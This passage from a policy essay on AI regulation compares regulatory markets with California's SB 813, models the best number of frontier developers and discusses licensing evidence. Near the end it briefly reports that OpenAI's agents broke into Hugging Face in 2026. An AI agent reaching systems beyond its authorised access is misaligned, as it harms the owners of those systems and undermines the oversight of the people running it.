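1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private organisations apply for a licence and show that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
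3. Every company in the field must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government measures the results and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while industry lacks the democratic authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under their scheme, elected officials would choose the goal and specialist regulators would compete to find the cheapest way to reach it. The government might then have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

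Their examples of outcomes mix different levels. An accident rate can be traced to particular cars. If regulator A's clients have 3 accidents per million miles and regulator B's have 5, and the limit is 4, the government knows to suspend B's licence. The rate covers a group of companies, so it is wider than an ordinary performance standard, but one regulator is still clearly responsible for it.

Traffic congestion and public confidence in the stability of financial markets, also among the examples, describe society as a whole. If A's and B's cars sit in the same traffic jam with thousands of human drivers, there is no separate measure of congestion for each regulator. Hadfield and Clark say that governments may develop techniques to assess how much each regulator contributed. This assumes that the attribution problem can be solved, and private regulators would not make it any easier.

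The scheme would also have difficulty limiting concentration of power. Suppose the government required a Herfindahl-Hirschman index below 1,800 and one developer grew to 60% of the market. Only that developer's regulator could restrain it, by telling it to turn customers away. The developer would then look for a more lenient regulator, and the government could not easily punish the new regulator, because the index measures the whole market rather than any one regulator's work.

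Hadfield and Clark admit that competition among regulators will be difficult to sustain if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. A regulator with one huge client would be reluctant to upset it. The scheme would therefore suit thousands of employers using hiring software much better than it would suit a handful of frontier developers. They also cite two failures of similar arrangements. Credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight, gave poor guidance before the 2008 financial crisis, and an underfunded US aviation authority oversaw Boeing inadequately before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

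### California's SB 813

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, uses some of the same terms. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop procedures and criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

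The bill was originally closer to regulatory markets, and closer still to Ball's proposal for private certification. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that private bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

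| | Regulatory markets | SB 813, early version | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Government | Private bodies propose plans for "acceptable" risk, subject to minimum state requirements | Nobody |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No | No |
| What happens to a private body that performs badly? | It can lose its licence | The state can decline to renew it after three years | It can lose its designation |
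| Effect of a good result in court | Not part of the proposal | Presumption of reasonable care | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |

The final law therefore doesn't adopt the model. The state approves auditors, but it doesn't set an outcome for them to achieve or require developers to hire one. The office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed the bill together with AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

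Voluntary audits may still change behaviour. A hospital could refuse to buy an unaudited model, or an insurer could charge more to cover one. The law would then have improved safety without limiting who may enter the industry. But it would do nothing about concentration. The early version covered dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and "malign persuasion", while the final one leaves the choice of risks to auditors, who are unlikely to count a client's large market share as one.

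### Few developers or many?

People who want few frontier developers argue that each additional one might have its models stolen or cut corners to catch up. People who want many reply that nobody could check the power of a single developer, or of a government that controlled it.

A simple model shows what they would need to know to settle the argument. Let N be the number of frontier developers and p the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year. Let q be the yearly chance that somebody would abuse the power of a sole developer, and assume that this danger shrinks in proportion as the number of developers grows. Then, for small risks,

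total risk ≈ N × p + q ÷ N

The total risk is lowest when the number of developers, N, is √(q ÷ p). If p is 0.1% and q is 2.5%, the best number is five, with a total risk of 1% a year. The risk would be 2.6% with one developer and about 2.1% with twenty.

If the conditions of a licence then made each developer safer and cut p to 0.04%, the best number of developers would rise to about eight. Effective safety rules are therefore a reason to admit more developers, and a government that used licensing both to raise standards and to keep the industry small would partly defeat its own purpose. The best number in the model would be lower if competition made every developer more reckless, because p would then rise with N.

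All these figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of p or q. The assumption about abuse may also be too generous. Eight developers that rent computers from the same cloud company, or all need the same minister's approval, would not check one another as well as eight independent ones.

Regulators could get some of the missing evidence by collecting the number of serious incidents per million agent tasks from every developer, which could show whether large companies are safer than small ones. The events of 2026 give little reason to assume they are, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic had incidents of its own. But these companies also run far more agents than most and may be more likely to notice and disclose what went wrong.

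It would also help to know how much licensing discourages newcomers. Many people blamed stricter regulation when the number of new American banks fell from well over 100 a year to almost none after the financial crisis. But in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), the Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich estimated that at least 75% of the fall would have happened anyway, because a weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable. Similarly, if the number of AI developers falls after a licensing law, the cost of computing power may be a bigger cause than the law.

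Another open question is how quickly unlicensed developers can catch up. Anderljung and colleagues assume that the most capable models will keep needing enormous resources, so that an authority can find everyone building one. If a small company could copy last year's best model for $1 million, licensing would not keep dangerous capabilities or power in a few hands. They accept that governments would then have to put more effort into regulating uses and defending against attacks.

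The authority's fairness may be the easiest thing to check, provided it has to publish its decisions with reasons. Outsiders could compare refusals with the test results. If two developers had similar results and the one that had criticised the government waited a year longer for its licence, that would be strong evidence of abuse.

There may never be enough frontier developers for a convincing statistical test, since one merger or one refused licence could change the result. Lawmakers could therefore give a licensing law an expiry date, as Hawley and Blumenthal would end their testing programme after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Before any renewal, a competition authority could report how many developers had applied, how many had given up and why. If licensed developers had no fewer incidents than unlicensed ones and newcomers had stopped applying because of the cost, the case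 for renewal would be very weak.
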